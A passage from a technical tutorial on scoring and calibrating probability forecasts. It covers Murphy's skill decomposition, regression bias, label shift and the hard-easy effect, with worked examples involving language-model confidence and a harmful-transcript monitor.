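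The remedy is to score every case with a proper scoring rule. If some errors matter more than others, the evaluator can account for that in the decision based on the forecast. Suppose that missing a harmful transcript is 19 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one. Flagging is then the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 20, so the evaluator sets the threshold at 0.05 and gives a penalty of 19 points for each miss and 1 for each false alarm. The penalties still depend on the outcome, but because the threshold matches them, an honest probability always leads to the choice with the lower expected penalty.

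The original monitor misses 8 harmful transcripts and raises 8 false alarms, for 160 penalty points. The other two flag everything and get 980 points each. Flagging nothing would give 380. If the penalty for a miss were 200 times the penalty for a review, the threshold would drop to about 0.005, and all three monitors would flag every transcript. That would be the right decision, since 8 of the 980 low-scoring transcripts are harmful, which is more than 1 in 200.

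The Brier score is closely related to this rule. If a miss at threshold c carries a loss of 1 − c and a false alarm carries a loss of c, the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the Brier score. An evaluator who cares mainly about rare, serious events can give low thresholds more weight, and the resulting score is still proper.

Lerch and colleagues use a similar method for forecasts of a quantity, which could be the severity of an incident. Each forecast is a probability distribution, so it implies a probability of exceeding any level. Their weighted score adds up the Brier scores for only the high levels, but it includes every case. In their simulation, the ideal forecaster scores 0.018 and the one who always forecast too high scores 0.575, where lower is better.

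Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score identified the better of two forecasts, and the ordinary logarithmic score often did at least as well as the weighted ones. They also found that the dilemma disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, because a good forecaster then does well even on the extreme cases. The dilemma is most serious for events that nobody can predict well.

A library of known incidents can still supply the hit rate, and a random sample of ordinary transcripts can supply the false alarm rate. The hit rate is trustworthy only if the incidents are typical of all harmful transcripts. If most of them were found because an earlier version of the monitor flagged them, the new version will probably catch them too, and the library will contain few incidents that both versions miss.

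## Measuring regression bias

The points in the running example's reliability diagram rise less steeply than the diagonal because the model's forecasts are more spread out than its information justifies. The slope of a straight line fitted to the outcomes measures this fault. Murphy's decomposition of skill then shows how much skill the model loses to it, separately from the skill lost to forecasts that are too high or too low on average.

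### Murphy's decomposition of skill

A *skill score* compares a system's error with that of a reference forecast. For probability forecasts, the usual reference is a constant forecast at the base rate b, which has a Brier score of b(1 − b). Therefore:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [b(1 − b)]

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and the constant forecast has a skill of 0. Anything worse than the constant is negative.

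Comparing forecasters with a constant forecast matters when they face different cases. In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Of the first diagnostician's patients, 10% had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Always forecasting these base rates would have scored 0.09 and about 0.25, so the first diagnostician did worse than a constant forecast and the second did slightly better.

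To split the skill into parts, let f̄ be the mean forecast, s_f and s_x the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes, and r the correlation between them. The mean squared difference between any two quantities can be written as:

mean of (f − x)² = (f̄ − b)² + s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x

For outcomes of 0 and 1, s_x² equals b(1 − b). Dividing by it and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

skill = 2r(s_f/s_x) − (s_f/s_x)² − [(f̄ − b)/s_x]²

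The first two terms equal r² − (r − s_f/s_x)², so:

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_x)² − [(f̄ − b)/s_x]²

Murphy (1988) published decompositions of this kind for several skill scores. The first term, r², is the *potential skill*. The second is the penalty for regression bias, and the third is the penalty for base-rate bias.

The second term depends on the line that best predicts the outcome from the forecast. This line is the regression of x on f, and its slope is:

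slope = r s_x / s_f

It follows that r − s_f/s_x = (s_f/s_x)(slope − 1). If the forecasts vary, the penalty for regression bias is zero exactly when the slope is 1. A slope between 0 and 1 means the forecasts are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. A negative slope means that higher forecasts go with fewer events, which r² alone would not show.

### Regression bias in the running example

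The 1,000 answers give these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean forecast, f̄ | .720 |
| Base rate, b | .700 |
| Standard deviation of forecasts, s_f | .227 |
| Standard deviation of outcomes, s_x | .458 |
| Correlation, r | .231 |
| Slope of x on f | .465 |

The decomposition is then:

skill = .053 − .070 − .002 = −.019

This matches the skill calculated directly from the Brier score, 1 − .214/.210. The penalty for regression bias is larger than the potential skill, so it cancels all the benefit of the information in the reports. Yet the mean forecast is only 0.02 too high, so an evaluator who compared only average confidence with accuracy would find almost nothing wrong.

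With 1,000 independent answers, a 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.34 to 0.59, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Another way to write the second term makes the slope easier to interpret:

penalty for regression bias = r² × (1/slope − 1)²

If the slope is positive but below one half, the penalty exceeds the potential skill, and the forecasts do worse than a constant forecast even when their average is right. If the slope is above 1, the penalty is always smaller than the potential skill. Forecasts that stay too close to the base rate therefore lose only part of their potential skill, but the penalty for forecasts that are too spread out has no such limit.

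Yes-or-no forecasts are often too spread out. The World Meteorological Organization's manual, *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, notes that forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes and have no overall bias beat climatology only if r exceeds about 0.5. For such forecasts, the slope equals r and the skill is r² − (r − 1)² = 2r − 1.

The nearly calibrated monitor that gave 0.60 to 20 transcripts and 0.01 to the other 980 has an r of 0.59 and a skill of 0.35, very close to r². Suppose a developer replaces the two scores with "flag" and "pass", which count as forecasts of 1 and 0. The skill falls to 0.18. The correlation stays the same and the mean forecast matches the base rate, so the whole loss comes from regression bias.

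### Where the names come from

Murphy called the bias in the second term "nonsystematic (i.e., conditional)" and the bias in the third "systematic (i.e., unconditional)". The word "potential" comes from *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, where Murphy and Epstein (1989) argued that the squared correlation measures potential rather than actual skill because it ignores both biases.

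They applied the decomposition to a small sample of forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns, made 1 to 10 days ahead. After about four days, actual skill was considerably lower than potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. The weather model kept producing detailed features at lead times when they were no longer predictable. A language model makes a similar mistake if its confidence varies a lot between questions for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right.

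*Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (Stewart and Lusk, 1994) combines the decomposition with a psychological model of how people make forecasts. Five of the components concern the information available to forecasters and how they use it. In their abstract, Stewart and Lusk use Murphy's names for the other two, "conditional bias" and "unconditional bias". Hall and Oppenheimer (2015) use the labels "regression bias" and "base rate bias" in a results table in *Error Parsing*, which compares their method of analysing judgments with the older correlational approach.

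Economists have used the same regression since 1969, when Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed it. In the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, economists check whether the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

### Correcting the slope

The fitted line also supplies a correction:

corrected forecast = b + slope × (f − f̄)

In the running example, this pulls the reports closer together and lowers their mean slightly.

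| Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Observed share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | .505 | .500 |
| 0.7 | .691 | .700 |
| 0.9 | .784 | .780 |

The Brier score drops from 0.214 to 0.199, and the skill rises from −0.019 to the potential skill of 0.053. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, explain why this gain is predictable. A linear correction with a positive slope leaves the correlation unchanged, and the root mean square error after the best such correction is √(1 − r²) × s_x. An evaluator can therefore calculate the corrected score without correcting any forecasts.

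Full recalibration would give a skill of 0.0533, which is resolution divided by uncertainty. Recalibrating with a straight line would give almost the same skill, 0.0532, which is r² and can never exceed the first figure. A large difference between the two would mean that the points on the diagram follow a curve, so a straight line would leave some miscalibration.

Mayer and Yang examined 32,400 sets of solar power forecasts, each from a different combination of physical models. The set with the lowest squared error had an actual skill of 36.1%, and the set with the lowest absolute error had 33.7%. Their potential skills were 36.4% and 36.1%, so most of the difference in actual skill came from how the forecasts were scaled.

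Potential skill is a poor guide if nobody will make the correction, and Mayer and Yang warn that badly biased forecasts can still score well on it. In the running example, the programming error that divided every report by ten leaves r² at 0.053, but the slope becomes 4.65. The actual skill becomes −1.86, almost entirely because of base-rate bias.

Brooks and Doswell fitted the same kind of line to their Oklahoma City temperature forecasts. One of the guidance products had a conditional bias in the opposite direction from all the others, which simple averages of the errors did not reveal. They suggest that a user who knew the line could adjust the forecasts.

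The evaluator should fit the correction on one set of cases and test it on another. The correction applies only to questions like those used to fit it, since models are often more overconfident on harder questions.

### A slope of 1 does not make the better system

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) uses linear correction to split a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For the Brier score, the miscalibration term combines the penalties for regression bias and base-rate bias, and the discrimination term is r² times the variance of the outcomes. The paper also develops tests of whether two forecasters differ in either term.

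One of their examples compares two models' forecasts of how much a stock index future would vary from day to day. The first model uses price movements within each day, while the second, simpler one does not. The table gives each model's score on a measure suited to this kind of forecast, where lower is better.

| Model | P-value of calibration test | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
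| Uses movements within the day | .001 | 1.775 | .034 | 6.732 |
| Simpler model | .991 | 2.522 | .000 | 5.951 |

The Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejects the first model but not the second, even though the first forecasts much better. The first model's miscalibration is statistically significant but small, at 0.034, while its advantage in discrimination is 0.781. Dimitriadis and Puke argue that banking rules based on calibration tests can therefore reject the best forecasts and accept poor ones. The same could happen if a company approved confidence scores only when their slope was close to 1.

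They also compared professional forecasts of US inflation with those from a consumer survey. The average scores did not differ significantly and calibration was similar, but the professionals discriminated significantly better under the new test. A difference in one component can be easier to detect than a difference in the total score, because variation in the other component adds noise to the total.

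### The slope on the log-odds scale

A linear correction can produce impossible probabilities. If the mean forecast and the base rate are both 0.5 and the slope is 1.5, a forecast of 0.1 becomes −0.1. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the line to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds of the event = a + c × log-odds of f

Calibrated forecasts have a = 0 and c = 1. The coefficient c is the *logistic calibration slope*. As with Murphy's slope, a value below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a value above 1 means they are too cautious. Platt scaling uses the same equation to correct forecasts.

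For the running example, a is 0.40 and c is 0.41. The corrected forecasts are 0.51, 0.68 and 0.79, close to those from the straight line. The two slopes, 0.41 and 0.465, differ because they measure the spread on different scales, but both reflect the same fault.

The slopes on the two scales can differ more when the base rate is wrong. The weights that Alves and Vermeersch used to train their classifier divided the odds by about three, so, ignoring other errors, reports of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 should be 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. On the log-odds scale, these points lie on a line with a slope of 1, which correctly shows that every forecast needs the same shift. On the probability scale, they form a curve, with a slope of 1.0 between the first two points and 0.6 between the last two. Someone who saw only the slope of a straight line fitted to the probabilities might conclude that the classifier exaggerated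 the differences between answers.

The logistic slope can't be computed directly when forecasts are exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. Language models often report 100% confidence, so the evaluator has to replace these reports with a value such as 0.99 or 0.999, and the choice affects the slope. Murphy's slope needs no such adjustment, and its penalty is one of the terms that sum to the skill. It is therefore useful to report Murphy's slope as the measure of regression bias and to use the logistic fit for correction.

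### Why calibrated forecasters look overconfident on their errors

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high average confidence on its wrong answers. The decomposition shows how high that average should be.

Suppose that the forecasts are calibrated, so the event frequency at each forecast value f is f. Among all cases with that forecast, a share f are events. The mean forecast for the event cases is therefore the mean of f² divided by b, and the non-event cases supply the rest of the overall mean:

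mean forecast when x = 1: b + s_f²/b

mean forecast when x = 0: b − s_f²/(1 − b)

For calibrated forecasts, the difference between the average forecast when the event occurs and when it does not is s_f²/[b(1 − b)], or s_f²/s_x². Regressing outcomes on calibrated forecasts gives a slope of 1, so r equals s_f/s_x and the difference equals r². With a correlation of 0.3, the average forecast is only 0.09 higher when the event occurs.

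Substituting r² b(1 − b) for s_f² gives a simple expression for the mean confidence on wrong answers:

mean forecast when x = 0: b(1 − r²)

After full recalibration, the model in the running example has an average confidence of 0.716 when it is right and 0.663 when it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy and an r² of 0.20 would have an average confidence of 0.72 when it is wrong. Its r² would have to exceed 0.44 for that average to fall below 0.5.

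Before recalibration, the running example's average on wrong answers was lower, at 0.640, because the 100 wrong answers marked 0.3 pulled it down.

Confident mistakes are still a problem for users, but lowering all of a calibrated model's reports would only spoil the calibration.

### Yates's covariance decomposition

Yates used the two outcome means directly to split the Brier score. Let g be the mean forecast for events minus the mean forecast for non-events. The covariance between forecasts and outcomes is g × b(1 − b), and the decomposition is:

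Brier score = b(1 − b) + minimum forecast variance + excess forecast variance + (f̄ − b)² − 2 × covariance

The minimum forecast variance is g² × b(1 − b). This is how much the forecasts would vary if every event case received the same forecast and every non-event case received another. The excess is the rest of s_f². In the running example, g is 0.114, and the terms are:

.2100 + .0027 + .0489 + .0004 − .0480 = .2140

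Yates regarded the covariance as central to forecasting skill and the excess variance as a sign that forecasters were responding to things unrelated to the event. This may have happened in his own study, where people tended to forecast 0.5 when they felt they knew little about an event, even though how much they thought they knew had little to do with how good their forecasts were.

About 95% of the forecast variance in the running example is excess. This share always equals 1 − r², so it stays at 95% after the linear correction, even though the amount of excess variance drops from 0.049 to 0.011. To remove the excess entirely, the model would have to give all its correct answers one confidence and all its wrong answers another, which requires knowing which are which. Murphy's penalty for regression bias is easier to act on because it isolates the part of the Brier score that changing the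 spread can remove.

Neither decomposition requires bins, so both work for a probe with continuous scores and for a model that reports only a few values. Yates's covariance also keeps its sign, so a negative value reveals a reversed scale.

### Overconfident and underconfident in the same data

In the 1990s, psychologists found that random error alone could produce a slope below 1. Studies of human judgment that sorted cases by objective probability had generally found people too cautious, while those that sorted cases by stated probability had generally found them overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by sorting the cases both ways.

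They explained this with a model in which each person has a true judgment but reports it with random error. In an invented example, a judge assesses 600 events, of which 200 have a true probability of 0.2, 200 have 0.5 and 200 have 0.8. The judge knows these probabilities, but a random error multiplies the reported odds by four in half the cases and divides them by four in the other half. For an event with a probability of 0.8, the true odds are 4 to 1, so the judge reports either 16 to 1 (0.94) or even odds (0.50).

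Sorted by true probability, the reports look too cautious:

| True probability | Reports | Mean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 or 0.50 | .28 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 or 0.80 | .50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 or 0.94 | .72 |

Sorted by report, they look too extreme:

| Report | Number of events | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 100 | .20 |
| 0.20 | 100 | .50 |
| 0.50 | 200 | .50 |
| 0.80 | 100 | .50 |
| 0.94 | 100 | .80 |

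The first pattern arises because the scale ends at 0 and 1, so an error can raise a report of 0.8 by at most 0.2 but can lower it by more. The second arises because the highest reports tend to be ones that error has raised. For example, all 100 events with a report of 0.80 had a true probability of 0.5.

The slope of x on f in this example is 0.465, the same as in the running example, although the judge has no systematic tendency to exaggerate. We therefore cannot tell from the slope alone whether a forecaster exaggerates or is just inconsistent.

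### Telling noise from systematic bias

Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method for estimating how much overconfidence is due to random error. They compared the overconfidence in a set of judgments with the amount that a model of perfectly calibrated judgments plus random error would predict. In a new study, they found clear overconfidence beyond that amount.

An evaluator can apply the same idea to a language model by asking for its confidence in the same answer several times, in separate sessions. If the reports are calibrated true judgments plus independent errors with variance V, the expected slope is:

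slope from noise alone = 1 − V/s_f²

In the running example, noise alone could explain the slope of 0.465 only if V were 0.028, a standard deviation of about 0.17 across repeated reports on the same answer. If the standard deviation were only 0.05, noise alone would give a slope of 0.95, and most of the regression bias would have to be systematic. The formula is approximate because reports cannot go below 0 or above 1.

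Repeating the same prompt can miss some of the noise. A model set to give its most likely output may return the same number every time, but a different one when the evaluator rewords the request. The evaluator should therefore vary whatever will vary in use, such as the wording or the order of the options.

The distinction makes no difference to a user who sees only the report, because a report of 0.94 that comes true 80% of the time is misleading whatever the cause. Noise can also add more error than the slope suggests. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) includes a forecaster who knows the predictable part of a quantity but adds random noise to it. The predictable and unpredictable parts each have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The noise raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.5. Regression bias accounts for 0.17 of the increase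 and lost information for 0.33, and correcting the slope removes only the regression bias.

The best remedy depends on whether the judge's error is random or systematic. In the example with 600 events, random error lowers the judge's skill from 0.24 to −0.03. Correcting the slope raises it only to 0.08. Asking the judge twice and averaging the two log-odds, with no other correction, raises it to 0.11 if the two errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce systematic exaggeration, which is the same every time, but a change of scale can remove it completely.

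### Slopes for language models

Evaluations of language models usually report ECE, the Brier score or AUROC, but not the slope. The published figures are sometimes enough to bound the slope.

In the study of medical questions by Omar and colleagues, GPT-4o's mean confidence was 5.4 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, with standard deviations of about 15 points in each group. The slope equals the gap between the two means multiplied by b(1 − b) and divided by s_f², where b is the share of answers that were right and s_f² is the variance of the confidence reports. Since b(1 − b) cannot exceed 0.25, the slope was at most about 0.6 whatever the model's accuracy. With an accuracy of 75%, the slope would be about 0.44. GPT-4o's reports were therefore too spread out, even though its average confidence was moderate, near 60%, and most of their variation was unrelated to whether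 its answers were right.

The results of Xi and colleagues for Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA-Verified also allow an estimate of regression bias. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.661 and a reliability error of 0.480. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean forecast was 0.661 too high, and the square of that gap, 0.437, accounts for most of the reliability error. The remaining 0.043 comes from differences in overconfidence between levels. Because accuracy barely changed between levels, the reports must have had a standard deviation of about 0.2. The slope was then at most about 0.2, which means the reports were far too extreme. Base-rate bias was still the larger fault and contributed more than 80% of the Brier score of 0.532.

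The same fault seems to dominate in smaller models. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal components that raise stated confidence in two models with about 3 billion parameters. They then changed each component's activity while the model was reporting its confidence, either by replacing it with a fixed average (*ablation*) or by shifting it by an adjustable amount (*steering*). These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

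| Setting | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | .570 | .495 |
| Ablation | .018 | .161 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | .196 | .189 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | .063 | .146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | .020 | .161 |

If the unchanged model was overconfident at every level, subtracting 0.57 from all its reports would have brought the Brier score down to about 0.17. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from removing base-rate bias. Steering at a strength of 0.5 has the best Brier score even though its ECE is more than three times that of ablation, so its reports almost certainly separated right from wrong answers better than ablation's did.

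These estimates all come from older or smaller models and may not hold for current ones. In *EarthRecord*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was on average 0.19 more confident when right than when wrong, a gap more than three times GPT-4o's. If it was right half the time and its reports had a standard deviation of 0.15 within both the right and the wrong answers, the slope would be about 1.5, meaning its reports were too cautious. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the slope would be about 0.66, meaning they were too extreme. Readers could calculate the slope and every term of Murphy's decomposition if evaluations published the accuracy, the mean confidence on right and on wrong answers, and the standard deviation of all the reports.

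## When the mix of tasks changes

An evaluator who has filled in the table on one set of questions usually wants to know how the system will do on another. The new questions may be harder, or harm may be much rarer in a monitor's real use than in its test set. With the likelihood-base-rate factorization, the evaluator can make a simple prediction by changing p(x), keeping p(f|x) fixed, and recalculating the rest of the table. A change in p(x) that leaves p(f|x) the same is called a *label shift*.

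### Changing only the base rate

At each forecast value, the odds of the event are the likelihood ratio times the base-rate odds. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio alone. If b is the old base rate and b′ the new one, then:

new odds at f = old odds at f × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose the model in the running example moves to harder questions and gets 40% of them right instead of 70%. The base-rate odds fall from 2.33 to 0.67, so the odds at every forecast value shrink to 0.286 times their previous value. For answers marked 0.9, the odds fall from 3.55 to 1.01, which means only about half of those answers are now correct. The table also shows a move to easier questions.

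| | Base rate .40 | Base rate .70 | Base rate .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct at 0.3 | .22 | .50 | .79 |
| Share correct at 0.7 | .40 | .70 | .90 |
| Share correct at 0.9 | .50 | .78 | .93 |
| Mean forecast | .69 | .72 | .74 |
| ECE | .29 | .10 | .16 |
| AUROC | .62 | .62 | .62 |
| Brier score | .325 | .214 | .140 |
| Skill | −.36 | −.02 | −.55 |

Every report is too high on the hard questions and too low on the easy ones. The distribution of confidence is the same as before among the model's right answers and among its wrong ones, so AUROC does not change. The Brier score is best on the easy questions, but skill is worst there because a constant forecast of 0.90 would also do very well.

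Recalibrating on the original questions would not have prevented this. The recalibrated reports of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.78 would have an ECE of 0.28 at the lower base rate, almost as high as that of the raw reports. The *prior-odds correction*, which applies the formula to the recalibrated reports, turns them into 0.22, 0.40 and 0.50 and lowers the Brier score on the hard questions from 0.325 to 0.227. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every forecast. This constant can be very large for a monitor tested on a set that is half harmful and then used on ordinary traffic.

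Label shift makes some miscalibration unavoidable, because the likelihood ratio required for a calibrated report changes with the base rate. A model that is calibrated on both easy and hard questions must therefore have a different p(f|x) for each, unless it is always certain and always right.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have long known that people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. They call this the *hard-easy effect*, and label shift is enough to produce it. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean forecasts for right and wrong answers, and g the gap between them. Then:

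mean forecast = m₀ + g × b

overconfidence = mean forecast − b = m₀ − (1 − g) × b

In the running example, overconfidence is 0.640 − 0.886b, which is positive when accuracy is below about 72% and negative when it is higher. When accuracy falls by 10 points, mean confidence falls by only about 1 point, so overconfidence rises by about 9 points.

Random support theory, a model of human judgment, works in much this way. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes how the theory draws the strength of the evidence from one distribution when the event is going to happen and from another when it is not, and mixes the two in proportion to the base rate. Two further settings describe how far the judge leans towards predicting the event and how extreme the judgments are. For any environment, one combination of these settings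 gives perfect calibration. But people who concentrate on the details of each case tend not to adjust the settings when the environment changes, so the theory predicts that their forecasts will be too high when the event is rare and too low when it is common.

Åstebro and Koehler studied experts at a Canadian programme that assesses inventions, using 559 ideas whose outcome they could establish. The experts ranked the ideas well by their chance of reaching the market, but their forecasts were too high overall and too extreme.

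### LifeEval

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 language models. Across their question sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied widely between sets. Most of the models were badly overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and nearly all were underconfident on school science questions and SAT reading passages.

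Those sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built *LifeEval*, in which they could vary difficulty alone. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. With a margin of 1 year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

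Michael and colleagues then regressed overconfidence on difficulty, defined as 1 minus the best achievable probability. A slope of 0 means confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a slope near 1 means it hardly changes. The slope averaged 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. It ranged from 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. An automated judge found clear use of the life tables in about 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Among answers with no sign of the tables, DeepSeek-R1 still had a slope of 0.177 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a slope of 0.598, so memory does not account for the whole difference.

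The 11 models in the LifeEval study date from 2024 and 2025. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on a standard group of tasks and a hard group. GPT 5.2 mini's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.108 on the standard tasks and by 0.372 on the hard ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was slightly underconfident on the standard tasks (−0.025) and overconfident on the hard ones (0.196). These models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, so the exact levels depend on how the ratings are converted to probabilities. The hard tasks also came from different benchmarks. Still, the increases of 0.26 and 0.22 suggest that the effect persists in newer models.

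### Fixed likelihoods or unresponsive confidence?

The effect has at least two possible explanations. One is that the likelihoods are fixed, meaning that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on every task, and only the proportions of right and wrong answers change. Another is that confidence is unresponsive, so the model gives much the same number whatever the question. The extreme case, in which right and wrong answers get identical confidence, fits both explanations. In less extreme cases, a model may lower its confidence on hard tasks but not by enough.

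In LifeEval, the models' confidence responded too little to the difficulty stated in the question. The models gave one confidence for each question, and no model can know when a particular person will die, so the forecast for any one question is the same whether or not the event occurs. When the margin narrows from 20 years to 1, confidence falls for both outcomes, so p(f|x) changes. On average, confidence fell by 46 points while the true probability fell by 82.

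The other question sets allow a rougher test, because if g is positive, mean confidence must rise with accuracy under label shift. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Law school logic puzzles | 36% | 86% |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% |
| SAT reading | 93% | 79% |
| School science | 97% | 92% |

Between the first and last rows, accuracy rises by 61 points and confidence by 6, which is consistent with fixed likelihoods and a gap of about 0.10 between mean confidence on right and wrong answers. SAT reading does not fit this pattern, because GPT-4o was less confident in those answers than in its logic answers, most of which were wrong. All 11 models were more accurate but less confident on SAT reading than on the true-or-false trivia, which a change in base rate alone cannot explain. The format may have contributed, since the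 trivia prompt asked for one number and the SAT prompt asked for a probability on each of four options.

Older models came closer to giving one fixed level of confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on science questions at high school, college and expert level, and concluded that two of them, LLaMA-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, seemed to rely on a "standard" confidence. LLaMA's accuracy was 90% on high school biology, with an ECE of 2 points, and 31% on expert chemistry, with an ECE of 51 points. If LLaMA was overconfident at every confidence level on the chemistry questions, its mean confidence there was still about 81%.

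Xu and colleagues got better results on hard questions by asking a model how many of ten questions it could answer, without having it answer them. For LLaMA on expert chemistry, ECE fell from 51 to 22 points. On college biology, though, where the model was 90% accurate, ECE rose from 1 to 17. Much of the gain thus came from lowering confidence everywhere, which helps on hard tasks and hurts on easy ones. GPT-4o did better: its confidence also followed accuracy more closely. (The new figures compare estimated and actual scores on groups of ten, so they are not quite comparable with ECE for single answers.)

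*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam and found that they could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success rates on the rest. Irrelevant information added to the questions did the most damage on tasks the models had rated as easy.

### How the questions were chosen

A forecaster may also look overconfident on a hard question set because of how the questions were selected. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies in which people chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and stated their confidence. In 35 samples, the researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. In the other 95, the researchers had chosen the questions in some other way and may have favoured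 surprising facts, on which sensible reasoning leads to the wrong answer.

| Question samples | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | .73 | .64 | .09 |
| Representative | .73 | .72 | .01 |

Difficulty alone does not explain the difference. Among harder samples matched at an accuracy of .65, overconfidence was .10 for selected questions and .05 for representative ones.

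This kind of selection can create label shift directly, as balancing a test set by outcome does. Randomly discarding 500 of the running example's 700 correct answers would lower the base rate to .40 and leave the likelihoods unchanged. A benchmark has nearly the same effect if its writers keep only the questions that current models fail. Overconfidence on such a benchmark is real, but it is weak evidence about calibration on the questions people ordinarily ask.

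Juslin and colleagues also identified three statistical causes of the hard-easy effect. The first is regression, because confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, and the second is random error near the ends of the scale, where reports can move in only one direction. The third is that accuracy is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, so if people do badly on a set of questions by chance, the questions will look harder and the people more overconfident. Estimating accuracy from half of the questions and overconfidence from the other half corrects this. In 17 representative samples from their own laboratory, the slope of overconfidence on accuracy was −0.63. After correction for scale-end error and the double use of accuracy, but not for regression, it was −0.20, and its interval included zero.

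LifeEval avoids the problem of luck because its true probabilities come from life tables, and nobody selected its questions for being misleading. The ends of the scale still matter, though, because when the true probability averages 9.6%, mean confidence can be at most 9.6 points too low but up to 90 points too high. Random error could therefore explain part of the 25-point gap at the hard end. Evaluators who plot overconfidence against accuracy for each subject in an ordinary benchmark face both problems, and the only drawback of splitting the questions into halves is lower precision.

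### When label shift fails

The prior-odds correction relies on p(f|x) staying the same, but harder questions can easily change p(f|x). Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them. Even among problems that a given model had solved, harder ones went with less consistent answers to reworded versions (a rank correlation of 0.49) and more varied answers across repeated samples (0.44). For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem that three quarters of the reference models got wrong, but gave the right answer to only two of seven rewordings.

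A confidence score based on consistency would thus tend to be lower for correct answers on hard problems than for correct answers on easy ones, so p(f|x=1) would shift when the mix of hard and easy problems changes. Bao and colleagues' main results concern sampled answers, token probabilities and answer length, so they don't show that stated confidence behaves the same way.

If the forecasts already account for difficulty, the correction adjusts for it a second time. Suppose answers marked 0.9 are correct 90% of the time on both the old and the new task. Correcting for a fall in the base rate from 0.70 to 0.40 would lower the forecast from 0.9 to 0.72, which is too low.

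When the mix of tasks changes, p(x|f) can change as well as p(f|x). This can happen even under *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of the event for any given input does not, because the forecast is only a summary of the input. Suppose a model reports 0.8 on algebra questions, of which it gets 90% right, and on geometry questions, of which it gets 60% right. With two algebra questions for every geometry question, 80% of its answers are correct, and the report looks calibrated. With two geometry questions for every algebra question, only 70% are correct, although the model is as good at each subject as before.

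In practice, several things often change at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration methods on eight image tasks with realistic changes in the data. In four of the tasks, how common the categories were changed, and in all four something else changed too, such as the scanner, the patients or the location. They also found that methods that improved calibration on changed data often made it worse on the original data.

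### Checking the likelihoods task by task

The direct check is to grade some cases from the new task and compare p(f|x) with the old one, separately for each outcome. Suppose the running model answers 1,000 new questions, gets 400 right, and gives these reports:

| | Forecast 0.3 | Forecast 0.7 | Forecast 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, old task | .143 | .300 | .557 |
| Correct answers, new task | .250 | .325 | .425 |
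| Wrong answers, old task | .333 | .300 | .367 |
| Wrong answers, new task | .550 | .267 | .183 |

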